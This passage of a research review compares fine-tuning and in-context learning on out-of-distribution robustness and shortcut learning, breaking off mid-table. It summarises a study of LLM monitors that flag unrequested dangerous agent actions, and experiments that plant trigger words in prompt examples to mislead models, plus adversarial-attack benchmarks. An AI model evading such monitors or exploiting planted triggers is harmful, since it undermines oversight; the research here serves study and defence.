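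The middle four columns show results for the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy, which is the fairer choice. With that checkpoint, fine-tuning led on HANS by 9 to 12 points at 6.7 billion weights and by 8 to 11 points at 13 billion. At 30 billion, the two methods were within 2 points. In-context learning had no clear OOD lead at any of these sizes.

For the 30-billion-parameter model, the MNLI results were the reverse of the predicted pattern. In-context learning was 6 points more accurate than fine-tuning on MNLI but only level with it on HANS, so it lost more accuracy from MNLI to HANS.

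Unequal model sizes can make prompting look more robust than fine-tuning. In the same data, in-context learning with 30 billion weights beat fine-tuning with 350 million by 9 points on HANS after RTE and by 7 after MNLI, but it had no lead over fine-tuning with 30 billion weights.

Mosbach and colleagues repeated the RTE experiment with Pythia, another model family whose members share the same pretraining data. When they chose checkpoints by in-distribution accuracy, the two methods were level on HANS at 2.8 billion parameters, but fine-tuning led by 8 points at 6.9 billion and by 6 points at 12 billion.

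These results undermine the claim that fine-tuning necessarily makes a model less robust, but they are weaker evidence that fine-tuning is better. In-context learning barely worked in most of the models. Its reported average on HANS was about 50% with 6.7 billion weights, no better than guessing, about 53% with 13 billion, and 57 to 61% with 30 billion. Fine-tuning scored between 60 and 64% at the two middle sizes and slightly less at 30 billion. Fine-tuning therefore had large leads only at sizes where in-context learning barely worked, and those leads vanished at 30 billion, the first size where in-context learning began to work.

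Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, found that prompting was also weak in GPT-2-sized models, which scored 49 to 54% on film reviews with five examples in the prompt. Comparing the two methods on models of equal size is fair only if the models are large enough for both. Mosbach and colleagues expect the trends to continue above 30 billion parameters, but lacked the computing power to check.

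The fine-tuning in this study was also prompt-based. The input ended with a question mark, and the model answered "Yes" or "No" through its pretrained output layer. The study therefore compares two forms of prompting, one of which changes the weights. In a smaller experiment with 16 RTE examples, the researchers fine-tuned models with a new output layer, and these did worse overall than the prompt-based ones. This fits what Awadalla and colleagues found, that few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning is more robust than training a new output layer.

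The paper's main comparison, shown in the last two columns of the table, uses the fine-tuned checkpoints that scored best on the OOD data. In-context learning has no checkpoints to choose from. At 30 billion parameters, choosing checkpoints this way moves fine-tuning on MNLI from a tie with in-context learning on HANS to a 10-point lead.

Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a developer would not normally have the full OOD test set. They show that 50 labelled OOD examples are enough to choose good checkpoints of a 13-billion-parameter model, since accuracy on those 50 correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full set. But the developer would then have 66 labelled examples instead of 16, including 50 from the new source. In a fair test, the prompted model could use the extra examples too, for instance to choose a template.

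The conclusion that fine-tuning is ahead at 30 billion parameters both in and out of distribution is too strong for the 16-example results. Fine-tuning's out-of-distribution lead depends on choosing checkpoints by their out-of-distribution scores, and in-context learning was ahead on MNLI, the in-distribution test.

Results also varied widely by chance from one sample to another. In-context learning with a 30-billion-parameter model and MNLI examples averaged 56.7% on HANS, but its best run reached 72.3%, and only four of the ten runs did well. In some fine-tuning runs, OOD accuracy jumped from poor to good partway through training. The PAWS experiment adds little evidence, because only 10 of the 70 models fine-tuned on QQP did better on QQP itself than they would have by always giving the more common answer.

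As the number of training examples rose from 16 to 128, the larger models became more accurate on HANS, while the smallest models improved only on ID data. Mosbach and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on RoBERTa-large, in which more examples made the model rely more on shortcuts, and suggest that RoBERTa-large was too small. Their result does not directly contradict the decline Awadalla and colleagues found, since a model's OOD accuracy can rise while its effective robustness falls.

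Both OOD tests in this study were challenge sets, and Mosbach and colleagues warn that other datasets might lead to different conclusions. A model that doesn't rely on the overlap shortcut tested by HANS may still do badly on product reviews.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* matches the conditions more strictly, but it uses artificial languages. It compares the two methods on 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. Each model received strings of symbols generated by a set of grammar rules, either during fine-tuning or in its prompt. The researchers then checked whether it gave valid new strings a higher probability than strings with a single error. For the OOD tests, they changed one to five of the grammar's rules. Both methods did well only on the closest of these altered languages, and neither had an advantage.

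This design prevents a model from having seen the test data in pretraining. However, if in-context learning is more robust because it preserves a model's broad knowledge of ordinary text, that knowledge is of little use for strings of digits. The result suggests that in-context learning has no general tendency to learn broader rules, but the experiment does not test whether preserved knowledge helps on natural data.

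On MNLI, the same study found that fine-tuning does better OOD, as Mosbach and colleagues also found. The paper still recommends in-context learning for OOD data, arguing that it leaves the model's general understanding of language intact. This recommendation is based on the argument about weights, not on the measured scores.

The choice of model affected in-context learning far more than fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on enough strings, every model scored above 0.99 at separating valid from invalid strings, where 0.5 is chance. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average score for in-context learning ranged from 0.59 in the Llama-3 family to 0.78 in the Qwen family. Two researchers who matched size and data equally carefully could therefore reach different conclusions because they chose different models.

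### Adding an output layer

Liu and colleagues tested the second claim with BERT-base. They fine-tuned it both in the standard way and with prompts on random training subsets of many sizes, tuning the training settings separately for each subset. They then joined the results into curves to estimate each method's OOD score at any given ID accuracy. This allows the methods to be compared at equal ID accuracy, whereas Mosbach and colleagues compared models trained on the same number of examples, whose ID scores can differ widely.

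Most of the shifts were natural. Models trained on one inference dataset were tested on others, including the medical dataset MedNLI. Models trained on film reviews from IMDb or SST-2 were tested on the other of those two sets or on Amazon film and television reviews. Liu and colleagues also included HANS.

Prompt-based fine-tuning raised average OOD accuracy at a given ID accuracy only when training data was scarce. The advantage shrank as the training set grew and was gone at about 1,000 examples for natural language inference and 130 for sentiment. Beyond those sizes, models were equally robust with a new head or their pretrained output layer. One plausible reason for the advantage on small training sets is that a new head is hard to train on few examples.

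The average also hides differences between test sets. For models trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, prompts reduced the number of examples needed to reach a given ID accuracy but did not make the models more robust.

Zero-shot prompting was no more robust than prompt-based fine-tuning. Its scores lay on or below the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning, although the model had seen no in-distribution examples. If each labelled example from one source made a model more dependent on that source, zero-shot prompting should have been more robust.

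This does not necessarily conflict with the high effective robustness that Awadalla and colleagues found for zero-shot models. They compared those models with fully fine-tuned models that had a new head, whereas Liu and colleagues compared zero-shot models with the trend for prompt-based fine-tuning, which was already more robust in the few-shot range. The tasks also differed, since Liu and colleagues did not use prompts for question answering, a task for which models like BERT are poorly suited to prompting. They did not test few-shot in-context learning either, so their results cannot show whether its advantage would also disappear.

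Researchers can cite this study by Liu and colleagues on either side of the dispute. Nookala and colleagues cite it as showing that prompt-based few-shot learning is more robust than full fine-tuning, and say that Awadalla and colleagues found the same in question answering. They do not mention that the advantage was limited to small training sets, and without that limit the study appears to confirm a claim that it qualifies. Liu and colleagues set out to check how widely the result from question answering holds, and found that it varies with the task, the dataset and the method. They conclude that techniques for learning from fewer examples are "far from guaranteed" to make a model more robust.

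It may also be that the advantage disappears only with BERT. *How to Handle Different Types of Out-of-Distribution Scenarios in Computational Argumentation?* (Waldis, Hou and Gurevych, 2023) compared the two kinds of fine-tuning on eleven tasks, such as judging whether a text supports or opposes a proposal. The datasets have thousands of examples, so most of the training used far more data than the settings in which Liu and colleagues saw a benefit. The figures are average macro-F1 scores. The last column gives the score of standard fine-tuning when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

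| Model | Standard fine-tuning, OOD | Prompt-based fine-tuning, OOD | Standard fine-tuning, ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.8 | 66.4 | 78.9 |
| RoBERTa | 69.1 | 71.3 | 80.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 82.2 |

Prompts added more than 2 points for RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3 but did not help BERT. Waldis and colleagues connect this difference to pretraining. The models that gained most had trained only on tasks about individual words, while BERT learned to predict both missing words and whether one sentence followed another. ALBERT, which also had a sentence-level pretraining task, gained little or nothing from prompts.

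The largest gain was in classifying arguments about topics absent from the training data. Prompts raised DeBERTa-v3's score on this task from 64.0 to 74.6, close to the 75.2 that standard fine-tuning achieved on familiar topics.

Waldis and colleagues compared OOD scores without matching ID scores, so some of the gain from prompts could come from better performance on the tasks in general. Even so, the BERT results are not enough for a developer with a large training set to conclude that prompts make no difference OOD.

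### Different kinds of shift

Waldis and colleagues also tested in-context learning and found that its success depends on whether the test data differ from the training data in topic, domain or language. In a topic shift, the test arguments are about subjects that don't appear in the training data. In a domain shift, they come from another kind of text, such as news instead of social media. In a language shift, they are in another language.

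They ran in-context learning only on the seven English-only tasks, which cover topic and domain shifts. They prompted GPT-3.5, Llama-2-chat with 70 billion weights and Orca-2 with 13 billion, while the fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 had only 86 million. The size difference favoured in-context learning, as in the earlier studies, but this time in-context learning did worse on average. Prompt-based fine-tuning of DeBERTa-v3 scored 71.2, ahead of Orca-2 (66.2), GPT-3.5 (64.9) and Llama-2 (60.4). A much larger model therefore does not guarantee better OOD results.

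The fine-tuned model did best on topic shifts. In-context learning did better on two of the three domain shifts, those for stance and entailment. For each of these two tasks, the researchers had combined datasets that differ greatly in how common each label is. On a scale where 0 means identical proportions of labels, the difference between training and test data was 70.8 for stance, 12.8 for entailment, and 0 for the third domain shift, which was between groups of products in Amazon reviews.

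A fine-tuned model can learn how often each label occurs in its training data and apply that expectation to data where it is wrong. On stance, prompt-based fine-tuning of DeBERTa-v3 scored 33.0 on OOD data, while standard fine-tuning scored 63.3 on ID data. On Amazon reviews, where the labels were equally frequent, the corresponding scores were 94.2 and 93.9, so the new product group caused no loss. A model with a few examples in its prompt has much less evidence about label frequencies. The advantage of in-context learning on domain shifts may therefore come mainly from differences in label frequencies rather than from unfamiliar text.

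This is less certain for two reasons. One of the three entailment datasets is HANS, so the entailment result combines a natural shift with a challenge set. Waldis and colleagues also warn that GPT-3.5's pretraining text may have contained parts of the stance and entailment test data, which would have raised its scores on the two tasks where prompting did best.

The BOSS benchmark, published by Yuan and colleagues in 2023, covers a wider range of tasks. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists them as sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, natural language inference, question answering and named entity recognition, each with one large ID dataset and three OOD datasets. Waldis and colleagues cite the BOSS results as suggesting that in-context learning generally handles OOD data better than fine-tuning.

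A second survey, *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), reports that in BOSS, models that score higher on in-distribution data tend to score higher on out-of-distribution data, and that fine-tuning can make domain-specific models more robust. Fine-tuning can improve a specialised model while a large prompted model remains ahead of it, so these findings are compatible. They do not show which method would perform better if both used the same model.

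BOSS, too, may measure more than natural shift. *Robustness in Large Language Models* cites the BOSS paper as the source of DynaSent, a sentiment dataset whose makers used adversarial methods to find examples that existing models would get wrong. Differences in test data could explain the two studies' opposing conclusions as much as differences in models.

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) compared three kinds of model, all from the Qwen3 family. Each read a transcript of an AI agent at work and decided whether the agent had done anything dangerous that nobody had asked for. The first was prompted with no extra training, the second was fine-tuned on transcripts of this kind, and the third was fine-tuned on a related task, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. All the models received a question and answered with a single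 symbol, so the fine-tuning was prompt-based, though it used LoRA instead of full fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on the cyberattack data produced 75% of the gain on agent transcripts that came from training on those transcripts directly. A model fine-tuned in one domain therefore outperformed the same model with only a prompt when both were tested in another domain, which is the opposite of what the argument about narrow training data predicts. The benefit depended on how similar the domains were, and was largest for the cyberattack data.

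Data from the related domain also helped when the researchers combined it with agent transcripts. With the 8-billion-parameter model, results were still improving when the cyberattack examples outnumbered the agent transcripts by 14 to 1.

The narrow training did hurt performance when the question changed and the text stayed the same. After training on harmful requests, the model was asked "Is the user French?" about similar conversations. It still answered "yes" for the requests it had learned to flag, although it had answered correctly before training. A model trained to flag only cyberattacks also began to flag other harms, such as chemical weapons and misinformation.

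Further training on general instructions largely corrected both errors and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Martin and Roger relate these failures to shortcut learning, since the model appears to infer its task from the kind of text it is given and ignore the prompt. Testing on naturally shifted data would not reveal this, because the text changes but the question stays the same.

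### New facts and long prompts

The strongest evidence for in-context learning comes from experiments in which models learn new information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) took the same model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and either fine-tuned it on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. The facts were fictional and many of the words were invented, so the model could not have known the answers from pretraining.

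Their first test used 3,600 one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities. For some celebrities, the training sentences always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The test gave the description and offered four names to choose from. With all the sentences in its prompt, the model answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. It chose wrong names because those had appeared at the end of training sentences and the correct name had not.

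In-context learning also did better in three other tests, by varying amounts:

- One used 100 comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The test asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In-context learning had a smaller advantage here than with the celebrities.
- Another used 69 pairs of statements from which a conclusion follows. "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. In-context learning was much better at drawing these conclusions.
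- The largest used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories, arranged like real animals and objects but with invented names. In-context learning was better at reversing facts and combining them. When the articles gave only a category's parent group and the model had to infer everything else, it had almost no advantage.

For the largest datasets, the researchers put only one in eight documents in the prompt, because the model became less accurate with very long prompts. In-context learning therefore did better with less data, which strengthens the result.

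The two methods still differed in what the model could use when it answered. In-context learning let it find the relevant sentence in the prompt and reason from it, whereas after fine-tuning it had to rely on what it had retained from training.

This difference limits what the experiments imply about natural shift. When the source changes from Wikipedia to Amazon reviews, the answer is still in the passage given to the model. Lampinen and colleagues instead kept the source and vocabulary the same and changed the inference the model had to make. A model that cannot reverse a memorised fact may still be able to find in a review how long a kettle takes to boil. The results show that models use information in a prompt more flexibly than information learned by fine-tuning, which is a different ability from handling a new kind of text.

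Another of their experiments is closer to ordinary few-shot learning. The model learned an invented mathematical procedure from worked examples, then applied it to combinations of functions it had not seen together. In-context learning was better with few examples, but its accuracy changed little as the number grew, while fine-tuning improved steadily. The new combinations were about as easy as familiar ones for both methods, so neither lost much accuracy on them.

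The advantage also depended on model size. In the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on some tests, including those that required combining facts. This is consistent with the OPT results, where in-context learning caught up with fine-tuning only in the largest model. The main experiments used a single model, but Lampinen and colleagues expect the results to apply more widely, because other researchers had found the same failures and successes separately in several models.

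They also improved fine-tuning by having the model read the training documents in its prompt and write out what followed from them, then adding these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set matched in-context learning in many tests and sometimes surpassed it. The original training data did not contain the facts in the forms that the test required, and changing the weights did not in itself prevent the model from generalising.

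These experiments also used far longer prompts than earlier ones. OPT accepts only 2,048 tokens, too few for Mosbach and colleagues to fit 32 RTE examples. With a model that can read thousands of examples at once, researchers can give both methods the same large dataset. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* cites a 2024 study by Bertsch and colleagues as finding an advantage for in-context learning with many examples, and attributes that advantage to general language ability that fine-tuning partly erases. If that explanation is correct, the advantage should also hold under natural shift, which Lampinen and colleagues did not test.

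The two methods can also be used together, though fine-tuning may weaken a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights to translate English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German. They tested the models on general text and on specialised OOD text, such as legal and religious writing, with five translated examples in each prompt. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models made poorer use of closely related examples, and when the prompt contained a very similar sentence, the original model translated better than the fine-tuned one.

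Part of that result comes from an unusually helpful prompt. In one test condition, an example in the prompt was a paraphrase of the sentence to be translated, with the correct translation. The original model could do well just by recognising the match and copying the answer.

Putting examples in the prompt during fine-tuning did not automatically solve the problem. Models trained with randomly chosen examples learned to ignore them, and models trained with only the most similar examples did worse on sentences that had no close match. Malu and colleagues got the most consistent results by mixing related and unrelated examples during training. The resulting models translated about as well as the other fine-tuned models when the prompt contained no relevant examples, and better when it did. A developer who expects to receive a few labelled examples from a new source after training could therefore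 fine-tune a model without giving up in-context learning.

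## Whether few-shot prompting avoids shortcuts

According to Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, many researchers expected prompt-based fine-tuning to make models less likely to learn shortcuts, because it needs less data than training a new output layer and so gives the model less opportunity to learn one dataset's quirks.

However, a wrong rule is more likely to fit a small sample by chance. Suppose that half of all reviews end with an exclamation mark, whether they are positive or negative. In a prompt with four labelled reviews, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the exclamation marks perfectly separate the positive reviews from the negative ones. With 16 reviews, the chance is 1 in 32,768. A model may also use a shortcut it learned in pretraining, however few examples it sees.

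### Prompt-based fine-tuning

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tested RoBERTa-large with prompts, both without fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 16 to 512 examples per label, with five random samples at each size. For natural language inference, the template put a blank between the two sentences, where "Yes" stood for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction. They used HANS to test models trained on MNLI, PAWS for those trained on QQP, and the Scramble Test for those trained on SNLI. The Scramble Test has pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman".

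Before any training, the model scored 51.1% on MNLI and 62.6% on HANS. The HANS score is closer to chance, since guessing gives 50% on HANS but only 33% on MNLI, which has three labels. As the number of examples grew, MNLI accuracy rose to 84.3% and HANS accuracy fell to 54.8%.

The change was greatest for lexical overlap. Median accuracy reached 100% on pairs where this shortcut gives the right answer and fell below 10% on pairs where it gives the wrong one. The trained model labeled almost any two sentences with the same words as entailment, which the untrained model had not done.

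The table shows median scores, and the trained models used 512 examples per label. The QQP and PAWS figures are F1 scores, and the others are accuracies.

| Adaptation | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning with a penalty on weight changes | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
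| Standard fine-tuning | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Prompt-based fine-tuning did slightly better than standard fine-tuning on all six datasets, but the prompt did not prevent the model from learning the shortcut.

The number of examples affected accuracy on HANS more than the length of training did. With a fixed set of examples, accuracy on the difficult HANS pairs dropped early and then levelled off. A model trained on 32 examples per label did better on HANS than one trained for the same number of steps on 512. Utama and colleagues suggest that a larger sample contains more pairs that support the shortcut and hardly any that contradict it.

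This pattern may not hold for larger models, since the larger OPT models in Mosbach and colleagues' study improved on HANS with more examples. Fine-tuning can also weaken shortcuts if the training data contradict them. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on synthetic examples, models that answer questions about images relied less on misleading patterns, including patterns absent from those examples, although their overall performance fell.

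Utama and colleagues regard the loss on challenge sets as a form of forgetting, so their remedy keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. They add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

L = α · L_task + (1 − α) · (λ / 2) · Σ (θ_i − θ_i*)²

L_task is the ordinary training loss, θ_i is a weight's current value, and θ_i* is its pretrained value. The constant λ, which is 5,000, sets the penalty's strength. α increases during training, passing one half after 60% of the steps, so the emphasis shifts from the penalty to the task loss.

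The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points that fine-tuning had lost on HANS, but only about a third of the losses on PAWS and the Scramble Test. It lowered scores on the ID data by 1.6 points or less. A cruder method, freezing 18 of the model's 24 layers, raised HANS accuracy to 61.6% but lowered MNLI accuracy to 76.5% and made the Scramble Test score worse. These results suggest that changes to the weights cause part of the problem, but they do not show that limiting those changes solves it.

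*Belief-Sim* (2026), which predicts how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation, offers some further support. On one dataset, removing a shortcut feature from the input changed 11% of a fully fine-tuned Qwen model's predictions, but none of the predictions of a Qwen model with only its head trained. However, most of the fully fine-tuned models relied little on shortcuts.

### Cues in one sentence or in both

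HANS tests shortcuts that depend on comparing two sentences. Kavumba and colleagues call these context cues and distinguish them from contextless cues, which a model can use when it sees only part of the input. The word "not" in the second sentence of an inference pair is a contextless cue. Kavumba and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on both kinds of cue after prompt-based fine-tuning, with 16 examples per label for the inference task.

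They also used COPA, a set of questions that give a statement and ask which of two options is its more likely cause or effect. To find context cues, they shuffled the words in the answer options and trained RoBERTa models on the shuffled questions. The models still chose correctly 78% of the time. They classed the questions that most of the models solved as having cues and the rest as having none.

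For contextless cues in MNLI and SNLI, they gave RoBERTa a head, trained it on the second sentence alone, and split the test pairs in the same way. For COPA, they used an existing split based on a model that had seen only the answer options.

| Kind of cue | Test data | Accuracy with cues | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | HANS, after training on MNLI | 98.7 | 7.4 |
| Context | HANS, after training on SNLI | 91.3 | 31.7 |
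| Context | COPA, after 32 examples | 82.4 | 53.5 |
| Contextless | MNLI | 69.5 | 38.6 |
| Contextless | SNLI | 82.2 | 67.1 |
| Contextless | COPA, after 32 examples | 77.7 | 76.8 |

The clearest result is on HANS, where the model depended almost completely on the shortcuts after only 48 MNLI examples. Utama and colleagues describe a more gradual decline with the same pretrained model, so how quickly it adopts a shortcut may depend on details of training.

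The MNLI split is much less reliable. RoBERTa scored 90.1% from the second sentence alone, whereas a simpler model in earlier research scored 53.9%. RoBERTa scored 89.1% on MNLI with both sentences in the GPT-3 comparison by Si, Gan and colleagues. It seems unlikely that the first sentence adds nothing, so the 90.1% may reflect an error in the experiment. If so, the split mainly separates easy pairs from hard ones. The COPA split for context cues has a similar weakness, because a reader can often work out the meaning of a short sentence from its shuffled words.

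The last row of the table supports the original expectation. With up to 32 examples, the model did about equally well on COPA questions with and without contextless cues. With 100 examples, the gap was 4.6 points. A model given few examples can therefore avoid some shortcuts, though evidently not word overlap.

Kavumba and colleagues conclude that their models hardly use meaning, because shuffling all the words in HANS pairs changed few predictions. This is true of the model trained on MNLI. But shuffling lowered the accuracy of the model trained on SNLI from 57.0% to 16.7% on the difficult lexical-overlap pairs, so that model must have made some use of word order.

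### Examples in the prompt

In-context learning cannot cause the forgetting that Utama and colleagues describe, but a model may still learn a shortcut from the examples in its prompt or already have one.

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, present the best evidence that ordinary prompt examples do little harm. They compared RoBERTa models that had undergone standard fine-tuning with LLaMA and Alpaca models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, which were given about five examples in the prompt. The tasks were inference, paraphrase detection and question answering. They fine-tuned or prompted each model with examples from ordinary datasets, such as MNLI, then tested it on those datasets and on harder ones, such as HANS. The prompted models scored lower overall but lost a smaller share of their score on the harder datasets.

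A harder test set lowers any model's score, so in a second experiment they kept the harder test data and changed only the examples used for adaptation. Fine-tuned models did much better if their training data included examples from the harder sets. The in-context models did about equally well with either kind of example. Among the in-context results, model size significantly affected accuracy, but the kind of example did not (p = 0.72).

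Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. The fine-tuned models were far smaller and were trained on thousands of examples, and the makers of some test sets had chosen questions that similar models got wrong. The results are also hard to interpret, because a model that ignored the examples in its prompt would do equally well with either kind of example, even if it had learned a shortcut in pretraining.

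Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, found signs of such shortcuts. They gave ten models eight MNLI examples each and tested them on 600 HANS pairs. GPT-4 scored 97% where the shortcuts give the right answer and 64% where they fail. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 100% and 39%. Accuracy dropped less for code-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 that Si, Gan and colleagues used, from 92% to 81%, and text-davinci-002 was more accurate where the shortcuts fail.

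Most of these gaps are far smaller than the 91-point gap in RoBERTa-large after prompt-based fine-tuning, but these models are also far larger. The models probably did not learn the shortcuts from their prompts. Only about 0.6% of MNLI training pairs have the full word overlap that HANS relies on, so few eight-example prompts would include such a pair.

When the prompt showed models how to reason by describing the sentences' grammar before answering, eight of the ten became less accurate on pairs where the shortcuts fail, and text-davinci-001 fell from 82% to 2%. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) also finds that few-shot prompting is not enough to overcome shortcuts, but suggests that step-by-step reasoning may help. The ten models date from 2023 or earlier, before developers trained models to reason at length, so their results may not apply to current models.

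Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, put the shortcut into the prompt itself by writing prompts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one, every review labelled 1 was a positive film review and every review labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The label the model then gives a positive restaurant review shows whether it is relying on opinion or topic.

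With 16 such examples, GPT-3 relied much more on opinion than on the other features. But on sentence pairs, the original GPT-3 tended to follow surface features such as word overlap. Text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, tended to do the intended task instead. Averaged over the tasks other than sentiment, the original model gave the intended answer in 39.5% of the cases where the two features implied different answers, and text-davinci-002 did so in 59.1%.

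Replacing the labels 0 and 1 in the prompt with meaningful words added 11.9 points for the original model, about as much as including examples that ruled out the shortcut (12.9 points). A plain instruction added only 1.6 points for the original model but 12.2 for text-davinci-002. In-context learning therefore depends heavily on the model's prior about what the task is.

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted more obvious shortcuts. They added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to every prompt example with a particular label, then added the same trigger to test texts with a different label. On film reviews, the word lowered OPT-1.3B's accuracy by 5.8 points and OPT-13B's by 20.6, while the sentence lowered them by 21.8 and 33.7. The larger model started 6 points ahead but ended up less accurate than the smaller one in both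 cases.

Adding the trigger only to the prompt or only to the test texts made little difference, so the damage came from the link between trigger and label. One example was enough to create that link, and in prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one example did more harm than a trigger in four. Larger models did not lose more on every dataset, however. On product reviews, the sentence trigger lowered OPT-1.3B's score by 49.8 points and OPT-13B's by 34.6.

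In another 2023 test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received 16 examples with a less artificial correlation between sentence pattern and label. Eight examples shared one of the sentence patterns in HANS and all had the same label, while the other eight were ordinary SNLI pairs with the opposite label. The models then judged 2,000 new pairs with the HANS pattern, split evenly between the two labels.

The results varied with the pattern. One pattern consisted of pairs such as "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" and "The tourists shouted". When all eight pattern examples had the label "non-entailment", GPT-4 gave almost every such pair that label, and its accuracy fell from 58% with no examples to 51%. The same kind of prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 59% to 78%. On pairs such as "The artists that supported the senators shouted" and "The senators shouted", examples labelled "non-entailment"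 raised GPT-4's accuracy from 95% to 100%. Related examples can make a task clearer even when they all have the same label.

GPT-4 was easier to mislead than GPT-3.5 when the cue was a nonsense word. In one prompt, all 16 examples were negative reviews, but the eight that contained the nonsense word were falsely labelled "positive". GPT-4 labelled 89% of test reviews containing that word as positive, compared with 30% for GPT-3.5. Only the nonsense word explained the labels in the prompt, so a model that is better at finding patterns will be more likely to use it. This is consistent with the effect of model size that Tang and colleagues found in most of their tests.

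*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) used an artificial task in which a model must revise a rule when it sees new evidence. A score of 1 means the model changed its answers as much as an ideal reasoner would. Versions of the open model OLMo 3 Instruct scored 0.13 to 0.36 on inputs that had almost always had the same label in earlier examples, and 0.47 to 0.67 on other inputs. The difference disappeared when the earlier examples used different label symbols from the test. The models had therefore learned which label usually went with which input, and this interfered with their use of the rule.

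Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained models specifically to classify from examples in the prompt. Models trained the conventional way were susceptible to misleading features, but training on a wide variety of synthetic tasks produced a model that also worked on new tasks. Susceptibility to misleading features therefore depends partly on how a model learned to use its prompt.

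Fine-tuned models can learn rare cues too. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) describes a classifier trained on film reviews in which certain actors' names were associated with a particular label. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data, the classifier mislabelled every test review whose correct label differed from the one associated with the name. However, a prompt is short enough for a developer to check for such cues by eye.

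### What challenge sets can establish

A challenge set can show which mistake a model is making, whereas a lower score on Amazon reviews could have many causes. If a model correctly predicts that "The president was advised by the doctor" implies "The doctor advised the president", but wrongly predicts that "The president advised the doctor" implies it too, the model is probably relying on the words the sentences share.

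This precision comes from using sentences that are rare elsewhere, so a low score is little help in estimating the loss under natural shift. Very few MNLI training pairs contradict the overlap shortcut. If a new source had the same proportion of such pairs, a model that always followed the shortcut would lose less than 0.1 percentage points because of it. The model could lose far more on a source full of reworded claims. Predicting the loss requires knowing how often the shortcut fails in the new source.

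HANS and PAWS test a different ability from adversarial attacks, and they are not aimed at a given model either. An attack succeeds when the model changes its answer but should not have. In many PAWS pairs, swapping two words changes the correct label, so the model is wrong if it keeps the same answer. A model that ignored word order would be immune to any attack that only reordered words without changing the meaning, yet it would fail on PAWS.

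Some studies combine these kinds of test. Weber and colleagues' harder test sets include HANS and PAWS, questions that people wrote to fool a model, and the natural shifts that Miller and colleagues collected for question answering. Their combined result cannot show which kind of robustness in-context learning provides. The triggers that Tang and colleagues planted are closer to an attack, but the attacker would need to control both the examples in the prompt and the text to be labelled.

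## Two studies of deliberate attacks that disagree

In 2023, two research groups tested whether prompt-based fine-tuning makes a model easier or harder to attack than standard fine-tuning does. Nookala and colleagues found plain prompt-based fine-tuning less robust, while Raman, Maini and colleagues, in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, found it considerably more robust. Both groups trained the model's weights and attacked only the text to be classified, so neither result is about in-context learning.

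### Few-shot models on a fixed set of attacks

Nookala and colleagues trained ALBERT-xxlarge, a model with 235 million weights, on 64 labelled examples per class from each of six GLUE tasks. They then tested it on the matching parts of AdvGLUE, the static set of adversarial examples. In one altered film review, "original" is misspelled as "oriignal". Two of the six tasks come from MNLI, which has one test set with the same kinds of text as its training data and another with different kinds.

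They tested three forms of prompt-based fine-tuning:

- LM-BFF, developed by Gao and colleagues, wraps the input in one template and adds a similar solved example for each label. At test time it combines the predictions from different sets of solved examples.
- PET, the method of Schick and Schütze, here combines models trained with four pairs of template and verbalizer. It puts no solved examples in the input, and Nookala and colleagues left out its final classifier.
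- iPET also uses unlabelled text. Two models train on separate samples of labelled examples, each labels new text for the other to train on, and the process runs for three generations.

The table compares these methods with standard fine-tuning, averaged over the six tasks.

| Method | Training examples | GLUE accuracy | AdvGLUE accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
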